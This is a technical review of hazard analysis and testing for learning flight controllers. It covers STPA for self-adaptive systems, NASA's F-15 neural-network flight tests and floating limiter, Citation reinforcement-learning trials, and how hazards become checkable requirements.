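STPA suits learning controllers because it does not assume that accidents require a component to fail. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Sensors on the legs detected landing but also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

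Thomas (2024) describes the same kind of accident in STPA terms. The unsafe control action is a command to disable the thruster while the spacecraft is in the air. The cause is a process model that wrongly registers a landing when the legs vibrate as they unfold. An engineer who asked only how the legs, the sensors and the computer could fail might have missed this cause.

Learning can go wrong in the same way, as in the earlier example of an aircraft that learns while taxiing. Leveson and Thomas note that the gains of an ordinary PID controller embody assumptions about how the plant behaves, and that wrong assumptions can make the loop unstable. A learning controller's weights do too, and the adaptation law changes them in flight. The adaptation law is therefore a second controller whose output forms part of the first controller's process model, and it needs its own analysis.

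The handbook also states that, in every comparison made, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. This claim needs independent support, because the handbook's authors developed and teach STPA and refer readers to presentations at their own workshops. Some independent support exists for ordinary systems, but it doesn't settle how well STPA works when the controller changes.

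### Adaptation as a control action

In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) extended STPA to self-adaptive systems, to their knowledge for the first time. They object that earlier analyses concentrated on failed components and on the managed system, which acts on the world. Those analyses mostly assumed that the managing system, which changes the managed system, would make its changes correctly.

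In the control structure, the managing system sits above the managed system and commands it. Each adaptation is therefore a control action, and engineers can ask whether it might be missing, unwanted, badly timed or of the wrong duration. Another controller, such as an operator who changes the goals, can sit above the managing system.

Diemert and Weber build the managing system from five parts, following a common design called MAPE-K (Monitor, Analyse, Plan, Execute, Knowledge). As an illustration, the last column below matches these parts to the later F-15 controller.

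| Part | Task | Nearest equivalent in the F-15 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Records the state of the system and its surroundings | The calculation of the learning signal Z |
| Analyser | Decides whether to adapt and generates options | The dead zone, which decides whether to learn |
| Planner | Selects an option and a way to reach it | The adaptation law, which computes the change in each weight |
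| Executor | Applies the change | The software that stores the new weights |
| Knowledge | Holds the shared models and goals | The reference model, learning gains and weight limits |

The F-15 fits MAPE-K only loosely, because a MAPE-K managing system generates options and picks the best, while the F-15's law computed a single change and applied it. Diemert and Weber warn that their method may not suit designs that depart from MAPE-K. The diagram is still useful because it shows that both loops can depend on the same sensors. A drifting sensor would then give wrong readings to both the controller and the law that is supposed to correct it.

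### What the trial analyses found

Diemert and Weber applied the method to their water heater and to two systems from the research literature. Delta IoT is a network of wireless sensors that report to security staff, and UNDERSEA is an unmanned underwater vehicle.

| System | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
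| Delta IoT | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
| UNDERSEA | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

The heater's monitor may be late in recording a change in water flow. The managing system then selects controller gains for conditions that no longer exist, and the water may overheat. In one Delta IoT scenario, interference stops some sensors from transmitting, and the network needs a new configuration. The planner has not broken down, but its goals conflict, so it can't find a configuration that satisfies all of them and produces no plan. An incident then occurs and nobody alerts the security staff.

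These trials tested only whether engineers can apply the method. Diemert and Weber report that the diagrams had a useful level of detail and that they found nothing in the three systems that they could not represent. The number of unsafe control actions was similar to that in other published STPA studies. But the counts are weak evidence of quality, because the number of possible scenarios grows so fast that Diemert and Weber wrote only one or two for each unsafe action.

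Nobody repeated the analyses independently, so it is unknown whether another team would find the same hazards. Nobody compared the extended method with ordinary STPA, or its results with accidents in service. Diemert and Weber acknowledge both gaps and suggest a trial in which one group of analysts uses ordinary STPA and another uses the extended method. Given these gaps, their conclusion that preliminary evidence suggests the method is "both repeatable and effective" goes too far. The method is also untested on the kind of controller discussed here, because none of the three systems changes the weights of a neural network.

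### Four types of adaptation

The extended method adds a step in which engineers classify each adaptation into one of four types by how it affects safety. Diemert and Weber introduced these types in their earlier paper, using versions of the water heater as examples.

| Type | What defines it | Assurance needed | Water heater example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The adaptation doesn't affect safety-critical functions | An argument, made before use, that it can't interfere with them | A separate monitor closes a valve and cuts the power if the water exceeds 90 °C |
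| I | Every option is safe in all permitted conditions | Evidence that each option is safe, that the software can apply no others, and that switching is safe | The software selects from ten sets of PID gains |
| II | Every option is safe under stated conditions | The same, plus evidence during operation that the conditions hold and a safe response if they cease to | The software uses aggressive gains only for fast-flowing water below 2 °C |
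| III | Nobody can list the options or show them to be safe in advance | Evidence that the checking procedure is suitable, then a check of each option and continued monitoring during operation | The software changes a neural network's weights and structure |

The type determines what the analyst must look for. For Type I, the main concern is that a defect or corrupted data could introduce an option outside the approved set. For Type II, the analyst must also consider late or wrong information about the conditions. For Type III, the analyst must also consider that a fail-safe response could come late or not at all.

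Online weight learning is Type III by default, because nobody knows in advance which weights the network will reach. But the water heater's managing system tests each candidate network in a set of simulations before using it. It also tracks how long the water stays within 5 percent of the temperature limit, and resets the controller if that time exceeds a threshold such as 60 seconds in an hour. The F-15's law produced new weights every 12.5 milliseconds. Testing each set in ten seconds of simulated flight would require a simulation that runs 800 times faster than real time. A controller like this can reach unforeseen weights, as in Type III, but lacks the test before use that Type III is supposed to include.

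Designers can try to move learning into a type that is easier to assure. Adding an independent safety monitor makes the learning Type 0 if the monitor can always bring the plant to a safe state. A heater can be made safe by switching it off, but an aircraft in flight has to revert to another controller, which may be unable to fly the aircraft if it is damaged. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) also notes that a filter which overrides unsafe actions can hide that the network has forgotten how to act safely.

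Limits on the network's weights could make learning Type I, since Diemert and Weber allow infinitely many options, such as every gain within a range. The F-15's network had fixed weight limits, but Type I also requires evidence that every combination of weights within the limits is safe throughout the permitted flight conditions. If the evidence covers only some airspeeds, the adaptation is Type II, and the software also needs reliable airspeed data.

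### The four kinds applied to learning in flight

The following table is an illustration, not a published analysis. The control action is "learn", which allows the adaptation law to change the weights, and the hazard is that the aircraft departs from controlled flight.

| Kind | Unsafe control action | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Learning stays off after a tail surface jams | The safety monitor treats the large errors as a network fault and blocks learning |
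| Provided | Learning runs while the sideslip sensor drifts | The adaptation law receives no information about the sensor's condition |
| Wrong order | Learning restarts before the software has cleared unsuitable weights | The restart procedure doesn't require a reset |
| Too late | Learning starts when the aircraft is already beyond recovery | The software waits too long to confirm the damage |
| Stopped too soon | Learning stops before the correction is complete | A time limit expires |
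| Continued too long | Learning goes on when only sensor noise remains | Engineers set the dead zone for a quieter sensor |

The top two rows conflict because a jammed surface and a drifting sensor can both produce a persistent error, but the controller has to learn from the first and ignore the second. It needs more feedback to tell them apart, such as the measured position of the surface or a second sideslip sensor. STPA can reveal this need before anyone has chosen an adaptation law.

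The loop used earlier to explain fast learning also shows why it matters how long learning lasts. Suppose the adaptation gain and the network's input are both 1, and damage adds a constant disturbance of 1. Without learning, the error would settle at 0.5. To cancel the disturbance, the weight has to rise from 0 to 1. If learning stops after two seconds, the weight has reached 0.59 and the error settles at 0.20. If it stops after five seconds, the error settles at 0.02. A time limit that looks cautious could therefore leave the pilot with much of the original error.

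Engineers also have to consider learning that works correctly but has no effect on the plant. Suppose a limiter in the same loop caps the network's correction at 0.5. The error then settles at 0.25, so the weight keeps growing. After 20 seconds it has reached about 5.1, although 1 would be enough. If the limiter then switches off, the correction jumps from 0.5 to 5.1, even though the limiter and the adaptation law have both done what their designers specified. To prevent the jump, the law needs a signal that shows when the limiter is active, so that it can stop learning.

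### A continuum instead of a list

These entries treat learning as either on or off. The weights themselves are harder to analyse, because the method involves judging whether each adaptation option is safe, and gradient learning doesn't choose from a list of options. The F-15 network had 23 weights, so even if each could take only ten values, there would be 10²³ combinations. In an hour of continuous learning, the weights could pass through 288,000 of them.

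One solution is to group weights by how the loop behaves. In the loop with one learning gain, for example, the loop can tolerate little extra delay once the gain passes 12.5. An analyst could therefore cover infinitely many gain values with a single unsafe control action: "the adaptation law raises the gain when it is already above 12.5". For a larger network, the analyst could use the total gain in each axis, the direction of the response, or the strength of a new feedback path. These quantities are difficult to calculate for every flight condition, especially after damage.

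Another solution is to prove that a whole region of weights is safe and keep the weights inside it during learning. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for the largest connected region around the current weights in which every point meets a given requirement. If an update would leave the region, the software moves the weights back to a point inside it. The guarantee holds whatever data or learning algorithm produced the update.

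The two-input network from the discussion of forgetting illustrates how this works and its drawback. In cruise, the network's inputs are (1, 1). Suppose that any output between 1.5 and 2.5 is safe there. If the weights start at (1, 1), the analyst can allow each to vary between 0.75 and 1.25, because every combination in this box is safe in cruise. On approach, where the inputs are (1, 0), the correct output is 3, but the box limits the first weight, and therefore the output, to at most 1.25.

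Weights of (3, −1) would be right in both situations. But a box containing both (1, 1) and (3, −1) would also contain (3, 1), which gives an output of 4 in cruise. A slanted region could include the good weights without the bad ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use both boxes and slanted shapes, and suggest using data about likely future tasks to extend the region in useful directions. They concede that finding the largest region exactly is intractable. In the worst case, the region contains only the starting weights, which is safe but prevents all learning.

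Their tests covered tasks such as image classification and hate speech detection, which have no feedback loop through a plant. Anisimov and colleagues apply the idea to networks that choose actions, which is closer to control. For every state in which some action is unsafe, they list the safe actions. They then calculate a range for each weight so that, while all the weights stay within their ranges, the network always selects a safe action in those states. Each update is clipped to these ranges. In two simulated grid worlds, including one in which an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice, the method kept the network safe on its original task while it learned a new one. Networks that were only penalised for changing important weights stopped meeting the safety constraints.

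The guarantee covers only the original task. If that task is flying a healthy aircraft, the box may exclude the responses the pilot needs after damage. The proof also requires a finite set of states or a division of continuous states into cells. It assumes that someone can label the unsafe actions in each state or cell, which is much easier on a grid than in flight.

Movement within a safe region can still be unsafe, so an analyst who uses regions also has to examine the speed of learning, the delay in the loop and the order of the changes. In Diemert and Weber's terms, the region covers the adaptation options, but the adaptation actions need a separate analysis.

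Recent work on STPA for AI has not filled this gap. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts to help analysts find causes of loss of control in AI systems. It studies a simple arrangement in which people control a process that contains AI, and leaves out automated AI controllers. It also states that it does not fully address systems that modify their own training process or architecture. The first limitation applies to the F-15's later network, which was part of an automatic controller. Both apply to the earlier Dynamic Cell Structure network, which could also change its own structure.

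## What did simulation and flight tests reveal?

A hazard analysis can list what a learning controller might do wrong, but engineers need tests to find out how severe the effects are and whether the safeguards work. The main example in this section is NASA's F-15 Intelligent Flight Control System. Its engineers simulated damage in flight, let the network learn, and asked two test pilots to rate the result.

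The tests simulated two kinds of damage. In the first, the flight computer locked the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. A pitch command then produced only half the usual pitching moment and rolled the aircraft. In the second, the computer altered the signal to the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing that move with the angle of attack to keep the aircraft stable. It multiplied the signal by a number between 0.8 and −1.75 instead of the normal 1, and the aircraft became less stable as this number fell.

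In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe the precautions against operational hazards. The cockpit display allowed about 450 configurations, and the team tested a small subset of them. The crew needed up to 14 switch and button actions to engage the network with a simulated failure. Control room staff cleared each selection beforehand and checked it afterwards.

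### A sudden full command

The network ran on a single processor, so a fault there could send a wrong command with no second processor to check it against. A stability proof would not have covered such a fault, and *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) reports that the Lyapunov work toward a proof was "not conclusive". The team instead assumed that the network's command could jump to its maximum at any moment and stay there (a "hardover"). The safety of the flights then depended on limiting the effect of such a command.

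The pilots set their own requirement that, if the network disengaged, the aircraft's acceleration could change by no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways from steady flight (1 g is the normal pull of gravity).

The first safety monitor enforced the flight limits described earlier, which also covered acceleration. Larson and colleagues evaluated it using failure modes and effects testing, in which engineers insert faults and observe how the whole system responds. When they inserted a pitch-up hardover in simulation, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft still reached about 10.5 g.

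The monitor worked as designed, but it measured acceleration, which responds late to a command. A command first moves the tail surfaces, which start the aircraft rotating. The rotation increases the angle of attack, and the extra lift then accelerates the aircraft. When the monitor removed the command at 6 g, the aircraft was still rotating, so the angle of attack kept increasing.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the acceleration is rising at 15 g per second when the monitor trips at 6 g, and that rate falls steadily to zero over the next 0.6 seconds. The peak is then 6 + ½ × 15 × 0.6 = 10.5 g. A lower limit would reduce the peak, but one low enough to protect the aircraft would also have tripped in normal manoeuvres, because the test programme included turns at 4 g.

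In roll, the monitor never tripped, because the sideways acceleration did not reach its limit. Larson and colleagues still judged the response unacceptable. The wider of the monitor's two sets of limits allowed 1 g of sideways acceleration, twice the pilots' figure, so a response could break the requirement without reaching the limit.

### The floating limiter

The engineers moved the check earlier, so their floating limiter checks the network's command before the aircraft responds to it. The limiter places a window around the command, within which the command can change as fast as the actuators allow. The window moves to keep the command at its centre, but only at a set drift rate.

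If the command reaches the edge of the window, the limiter holds it there and starts a timer. It also stops the network from learning, which prevents the weights from growing while their output is capped. The system returns to the conventional control laws if the command stays at the edge too long, or immediately if the command crosses a fixed outer limit.

The published settings show how this stops a hardover in pitch. The network commands angular acceleration, in degrees per second squared. Before a failure, the window size is 52, the drift rate is 1 per second, and the timer runs for 0.10 seconds. If the window extends 52 to each side and the command jumps from 0 to 250, the limiter passes only about 52. In 0.10 seconds, that can add about 5 degrees per second to the pitch rate, compared with 25 for the full command. The system then fades the network out over one second.

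With the floating limiter, the same hardovers produced a peak of about 2.3 g. If that figure includes the 1 g of level flight, the change was about 1.3 g, within the pilots' limit of 2 g.

The engineers also checked the loads on the structure. They simulated rolls, turns and reversals, inserting a hardover half a second later in each successive run, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. In level flight with the canard multiplier at −0.5, a hardover without the floating limiter produced 11 g and more than twice the design load on the forward fuselage. With the limiter, the peak was about 2.5 g, and the load stayed well below the team's maximum of 80 percent of the design limit.

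The limiter stops sudden faults, but a network that gradually learns a wrong correction can stay inside the window. No single window size and drift rate suited every stage of a failure, so the engineers used a slow drift before the failure, a faster one for three seconds during it, and usually an even faster one afterwards. With a stabilator locked at its normal position, the final drift rate in pitch was 90 per second, so a wrong command that grew at 80 per second could reach the outer limit of 300 in under four seconds without touching the edge of the window.

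The floating limiter could also disconnect the network when the aircraft needed it. In some simulations of the most severe failures, the limiter tripped almost as soon as the network engaged, or during the manoeuvre. These runs used pre-programmed stick movements. When the engineers replayed recorded pilot inputs instead, the problem disappeared because the pilot had compensated for the aircraft's reduced stability. Burken and Larson report that the limiter disengaged the network 14 times, but do not say how many of these disengagements were justified.

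Bomben and colleagues explain that they did not lock the stabilator further from its normal position because suddenly returning to the conventional control laws might have disturbed the aircraft too much. A fault or another aircraft's wake could have triggered such a return. The flights therefore did not test the network on more severe damage, when a pilot would need it most.

### What the simulator could predict

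Before flight, the engineers ran the same test inputs through the original design, the translated program and the flight hardware. The outputs never matched exactly, partly because the aircraft's data link shortened 64-bit numbers to 16 bits, so the engineers had to decide how large a difference to accept. They recorded each failed test and corrected some faults by changing settings. They worked around minor faults with crew procedures, which avoided new software but gave the crew more to remember.

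Larson and colleagues recorded a pilot's stick, pedal and throttle movements during a flight in which the left stabilator locked after 7.5 seconds, and fed them into the simulator. The simulated and real aircraft responded very similarly. The main mismatch was in the network's yaw command, which was very small.

However, a replay cannot test how the pilot and the network affect each other, because the recorded stick movements stay the same whatever the simulated aircraft does. In flight, a pilot who feels the aircraft respond differently moves the stick differently, which changes what the network learns. The team also put pilots in a simulator with a cockpit and projection screen, where both pilot and network could adapt, but the cockpit did not move, so the pilots could not feel the accelerations.

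### What the pilots found

Two pilots flew close to another aircraft, moved out of position and corrected their position more and more aggressively. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Ratings below 4 correspond to Level 1, the best of three levels of flying qualities. Without a simulated failure, both pilots gave ratings of 2 or 3.

The table shows the pilots' ratings for holding a precise position with the left stabilator locked. Pilot B gave separate ratings for pitch and roll when the network was learning.

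| Stabilator position | Pilot A, no learning | Pilot A, learning | Pilot B, no learning | Pilot B, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal for level flight | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2° from normal | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4° from normal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no consistent improvement from learning. Pitch response generally got better, but the aircraft developed a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll. In such an oscillation, the pilot's mistimed corrections reinforce the motion they are meant to stop.

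Pilot A's first two ratings show how much a pilot's experience can affect the results. On his first flight with the locked stabilator, he rated the handling 5 and said he was "really having to stay out of the loop". On a later flight, with the same failure and still no learning, he gave it a better rating of 3. NASA had asked the project to demonstrate an improvement of one level. The network achieved that improvement over Pilot A's first flight but showed none over his second.

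The order of the tests makes the comparison harder still. The pilots flew first without a failure, then with the failure alone, and then with the failure while the network was learning. They had already practised with the failure before the network engaged, so an improvement could have come from the pilot, the network or both. A fairer test would have varied the order and used more pilots.

In a second task, the pilots aimed a fixed gunsight at an aircraft in a 3 g turn. With the stabilator locked at its normal position, learning improved Pilot A's rating for bringing the sight onto the target from 5 to 3, but his rating for keeping it there stayed at 4. With the stabilator at −2 degrees, Pilot B's ratings for keeping the sight on the target worsened from 2.5 in pitch and 3 in roll to 6 in both.

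The canard failure gave better results, although Bomben and colleagues report pilot ratings only for multipliers of −0.5 or higher. Without learning, Pilot A noticed a marked tendency to oscillate in formation. With learning, he gave the aircraft the same rating as he had without the failure. In the gunsight task, Pilot B's rating for keeping the sight on target improved from 2 to 1.5 in pitch but worsened from 3 to 4 in roll.

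The pilots also tried training the network with a few sharp pitch inputs before the task. With the stabilator at −4 degrees, this improved Pilot A's rating for keeping the sight on target from 5 to 3. At −2 degrees, his rating for bringing the sight onto the target worsened from 3 to 5. Training manoeuvres therefore do not guarantee that the network will learn something useful for the next task.

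### How one weight caused the roll oscillation

To look for the cause of the oscillation, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the weights recorded at the end of each task into a linear model of the aircraft and held them constant. They could then change one weight at a time, which would have been difficult in flight.

In one of the two worst cases, most of the unusual roll response came from a weight in the pitch network that had reached 0.33. Through this weight, the network had learned to feed the roll command into pitch, which reduced unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled. Setting the weight to zero in the model made the roll response normal again but brought back much of the unwanted pitching.

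Changing a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 could have removed the conflict. At that limit, the model's roll response was close to what the designers wanted, with no apparent drawback. But the network didn't learn this value because all the errors during the task, even while the aircraft oscillated in roll, were too small to get past the dead zone on that weight's input.

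Formation flying contributed to the problem because it consists mostly of pitch corrections, which produced little information about roll. The pilots had also, without noticing, begun to move the stick diagonally to cancel the roll that the locked stabilator caused. As a result, pitch and roll tended to change together. This lack of persistent excitation made it harder for the network to separate their effects.

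Bosworth and Williams-Hayes recommend a smaller dead zone, which might have let the network correct the roll response, but they warn that it would also make learning more sensitive to small errors. The designers had set the thresholds using simulated flights of a healthy aircraft, which could not show how large an error a pilot-induced oscillation would produce.

The same analysis explains why the pilots liked the pitch response. In one of Pilot A's flights, the frequency at which the aircraft responded most strongly to pitch commands rose from about 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second, so the aircraft felt less sluggish. Unwanted roll from pitch commands fell by about 30 percent near that frequency. One pitch weight had reached its limit, and a higher limit might have improved the response further.

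### Better margins, but no settled weights

The canard failure allowed a more direct test of stability. The destabilised aircraft needed a minimum control gain, so the relevant gain margin was how far the gain could fall before control was lost. Bosworth calculated the margins by combining flight measurements with a model of the control system. The table shows his gain margins converted from decibels to percentages.

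| Canard multiplier | Tolerable fall in gain, no learning | Tolerable fall in gain, learning | Phase margin, no learning | Phase margin, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.00 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.50 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not flown | 12° | Not flown |

At −1.5, learning more than doubled both margins. This result is the programme's strongest evidence that learning can make a damaged aircraft safer. The benefit was small when the failure was mild, as expected if the fixed controller could handle such failures without learning.

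But the margins describe the controller at one moment. Before each measurement, the pilot flew a standard series of manoeuvres that also trained the network, then moved the stick back and forth at increasing frequency while the weights kept changing. To calculate the margins, Bosworth held the weights at their average over this period, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. Comparisons with weights from other moments suggested that the approximation was reasonable.

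The weights did not clearly settle, especially after large failures. When the pilot repeated the frequency test at −1.5 without resetting the network, learning raised the loop gain further. The aircraft then followed the reference model more closely but had a smaller gain margin. The calculated response also developed a peak at about 15 radians per second. Bosworth warns that continued growth could eventually excite vibrations in the aircraft's structure.

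The controller did not measure its own stability margins. It reduced the error between the aircraft and the reference model even when this lowered those margins, and it would have reacted to the loss only once oscillations began. The rapid stick movements in the test would not occur in normal flight, but Bosworth notes that gusts or an abrupt manoeuvre to avoid a collision might affect learning in a similar way.

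These tests could reveal a gradual loss of margin because the pilot repeated the manoeuvre without resetting the network's weights. Resetting them before every manoeuvre would have hidden the loss. However, the published handling and margin results provide little evidence about other flight conditions. Bomben and colleagues collected all their ratings at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75, and the project dropped its plans for supersonic flight because of design difficulties and limited resources.

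### The X-15 accident

The F-15 engineers could trace the roll oscillation to individual weights because the research computer stored the network's signals while it was engaged. Such records matter even more after an accident. NASA tested self-adjusting flight control on the X-15 rocket plane in the 1960s, and one X-15 crashed in November 1967. Its controller adjusted its own gains but contained no neural network.

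Burken and Larson state that research on adaptive control declined because of the crash. This judgement about the field's history does not show that the adaptive gains caused the accident. To establish that, an investigator would need to know how the gains changed during the flight and whether they reached unsafe values before or after the aircraft went out of control.

High gains can result from a loss of control as well as cause one, because a large error can raise the gain whatever produced it. The evidence that the controller caused the accident would therefore be stronger if the gains rose before control was lost. Gains that rose afterwards might have made recovery harder without starting the accident.

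Simulating the flight with a different adaptation law could help show whether another design might have saved the aircraft. The result would still be an inference, and its strength would depend on how well the simulation represented the aircraft and its pilot. The F-15 results are a useful precedent because Bosworth and Williams-Hayes checked their linear model against flight measurements before changing individual weights.

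### Reinforcement learning on a Citation

NASA finished a later series of adaptive control flights in January 2011. Between November 2022 and December 2023, engineers in Germany and the Netherlands ran 36 trials of online learning on a Cessna Citation II, a small jet that meets the European certification rules for large aeroplanes. In *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) describe these trials as the first demonstration of online reinforcement learning for automatic flight control in this class of aircraft.

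The controller, which is not a neural network, first estimates from recent measurements how a small movement of a control surface affects the aircraft's rotation. It then estimates the future penalty for tracking errors and control movements, using a formula made of squares and products of the measured quantities. Finally, it chooses the movement that should give the lowest penalty.

At the start of a trial, the controller had no model of the aircraft. For the pitch tests, the computer moved the elevator in a series of alternating steps for about 20 seconds to produce varied data. In the early trials, the controller learned a model and stopped updating it, then learned how to control the aircraft and stopped updating that too. In later trials, after the initial period, all the stages ran at the same time and learning never stopped.

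Konatala and colleagues mark seven of the 36 trials as unsuccessful, including four of the first eight. In two early pitch trials, the learned model was inverted, and in one of these the controller's commands were inverted too. An inverted model resembles the hazard of an estimate with the wrong sign, which some stability proofs assume will not occur. In two roll trials, the aircraft departed from level flight during or after the learning period, which had been too short in one of them. In another trial, the response oscillated and the model predicted the aircraft's motion poorly.

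The summary doesn't explain why the signs were wrong. The estimator may have learned from poor data, or the software may have connected a signal the wrong way round. A hardware-in-the-loop test, which connects the real controller to a simulated aircraft, might have helped distinguish these causes. The team had planned one but could not run it because the aircraft model was not available in a compatible form.

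The last two failures occurred while the controller was learning continuously and the crew was changing the flaps, which alter the airflow over the wing. The controller succeeded in three trials in which the flaps moved from 0 to 15 degrees and back, but failed in both trials in which they continued to 40 degrees before returning. Yet it had passed tests with the flaps already at 40 degrees, though with slight oscillations.

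One explanation is that the controller could learn each condition separately but not manage the change between them. Another is that flaps at 40 degrees disturbed the airflow more, and the longer sequence gave the controller more time to fail. Two trials are too few to tell which is right, but a team that tested only fixed flap settings would have missed the problem.

Engineers can also search for difficult conditions in simulation before flight. Konatala and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to vary the aircraft's properties and find the combination that made tracking worst, then retuned the controller for it. The search changed the effect of each control surface by no more than 10 percent, so it could reveal sensitivity to moderate errors in the aircraft model, but not what happens when a surface has lost half its effect. Testers would also have to vary the sensor noise, the timing and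 the quality of the initial test signal to find out how the controller might learn the wrong sign.

The team set 15 design requirements but did not test four of them: the response to wind and turbulence, fault tolerance after an engine failure, handling qualities, and the speed and accuracy of the response. They tested adaptation to damage indirectly by lowering the flaps or landing gear, which changed the aircraft's behaviour in ways that engineers already understood and could reverse.

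The study also did not test how people interact with the learning controller. The computer generated the pitch and roll commands, so the trials could not have revealed an oscillation like the one Pilot B experienced. In the published flight records, each trial lasted at most a couple of minutes, which was long enough to expose an inverted model but may be too short to reveal slow drift like that of the one-gain loop.

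Tests on small vehicles, such as the racing car described earlier, can run longer because a crash costs less. But they cannot show how a damaged aircraft would respond, or what its pilot would do while the controller was still learning.

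## How is a hazard turned into a requirement that can be checked?

The F-15 pilots set numerical limits on how much the aircraft's acceleration could change when the network disengaged. Engineers tested the first safety monitor against these limits, and it failed. They could not have tested it against a requirement as vague as "the network must not upset the aircraft."

### The parts of a requirement

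A usable requirement states the hazardous condition, a measurable quantity, a limit on it, the response, and the time allowed for that response. The F-15's first monitor had a quantity, a limit and a response, but the response came too late to keep the acceleration down.

Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues explain in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that a non-learning supervisory program nearly always controls the adaptive controller. This program works with true-or-false conditions, such as "speed is at or below the maximum", so engineers have to reduce a requirement to such conditions if they want to enforce it in flight.

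The one-gain loop, in which sensor noise slowly raises the gain k until the loop becomes unstable at 15.08, shows how to choose a limit. A limit of 15 would be useless, because the loop would already ring for a long time after each disturbance. Control engineers often ask for a gain margin of two, which requires:

k ≤ 15.08/2 = 7.54

k starts at 5 and noise raises it by 0.1 per second, so it reaches 7.5 after about 25 seconds, roughly 75 seconds before the loop fails.

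This requirement rules out one of the earlier remedies, the leakage that holds k near 10, which keeps the loop stable but leaves a gain margin of only 1.5. Stronger leakage of 0.05(k − 5) would hold k at 7, but if the noise variance doubled, k would settle at 9 and violate the requirement. Projection at 7.5 meets the requirement at any noise level.

The time allowed depends on how fast k could rise in the worst case. The learning law is k' = 10y², so if a disturbance pushes the sensor reading y to 2, k rises by 40 per second. At that rate, it could go from 7.5 to 15.08 in 0.19 seconds. A response within 0.1 seconds would stop it at or below 11.5.

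| Part of the requirement | One-gain loop |
|---|---|
| Hazardous condition | The plant oscillates more and more because the gain is too high for the delay |
| Measured quantity | k, which the software reads from memory in every cycle |
| Limit | 7.5, if the delay is at most 0.1 seconds and the plant is undamaged |
| Time allowed | 0.1 seconds, for sensor readings no larger than 2 |
| Response | The software stops learning and returns k to 5 |

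The conditions attached to the limit matter as much as its value. If the delay doubled to 0.2 seconds, the loop would become unstable at a gain k of 7.23, so k could satisfy the written limit even as the plant oscillated.

Damage can make the requirement impossible to meet. If the plant changes to x' = 6x + u, the frozen loop is stable only for gains between 6 and 12.1. The best compromise is a gain of 8.5, which can rise or fall by a factor of about 1.4 before the loop becomes unstable, but this exceeds the limit of 7.5. The response would make matters worse, because a gain of 5 is too low to stabilize the damaged plant. Engineers therefore need a separate limit and response for the damaged plant, and a measurement the software can use to choose between the two sets.

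### What each kind of limit misses

Engineers can place limits on the network's outputs, its weights, its rate of learning, the behaviour it must retain, or its computing time.

| Limit on | Hazard it can catch | Hazard it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | A sudden full command | Slow drift while commands are still small |
| Weights | Drift to an unstable gain | A change in the plant that makes a permitted weight unsafe |
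| Rate of learning | A large wrong update | Slow drift, or compensation that comes too late |
| Retained behaviour | Forgetting a stored response | A wrong response to an input that nobody stored |
| Computing time | A growing network that misses its deadline | Any wrong response that arrives on time |

In the one-gain loop, a typical noise reading of 0.1 produces a command of 0.5 when k is 5 and 1.5 when k is 15. If the designer allowed commands of up to 3 so that the controller could handle real disturbances, the output limit would not detect this drift. The limit also creates a hazard, because the plant obeys x' = x + u and no permitted command can bring x back once it exceeds 3.

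A limit of 1 per second on the rate of learning would block the jump in k after a large disturbance but not the drift of 0.1 per second. After the damage described above, the controller would need at least 3.5 seconds under the same limit to raise k from 5 to 8.5.

The software can check that the network retains earlier behaviour by storing important inputs and recomputing the outputs for them after each update. The two-input network from the discussion of forgetting had to output about 2 in cruise. Requiring an output between 1.5 and 2.5 there would stop the harmful learning on approach as soon as the first weight passed 1.5. But it would also block the correct response on approach, because learning there changes only the first weight, which has to reach 3.

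Limits on computing time are the easiest to measure. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control*, timed several controllers for a loop that runs 100 times a second, which leaves 10 milliseconds per cycle. One adaptive controller, which reprocessed its recorded data every cycle, averaged 9.93 milliseconds with half a second of data and 32.4 milliseconds with five seconds. Because these are averages, even the shorter time would not satisfy a requirement that every cycle finish within 10 milliseconds.

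### Requirements for the period of learning

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues propose separate criteria for different stages of a failure, because an aircraft that has just lost part of its tail can't be expected to handle like an undamaged one. Failure transient criteria limit how far the aircraft strays when the failure happens and while the network is still adapting. Primary handling criteria apply once the network has found suitable weights. They cover the intended response to a command and unwanted responses, such as a roll when the pilot asks for pitch.

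The American military specification MIL-1797 offers a similar model for grading requirements by flight condition. It requires Level 1 handling in the normal operational range, but allows Level 2 in a wider service range and Level 3 in the most extreme permitted range.

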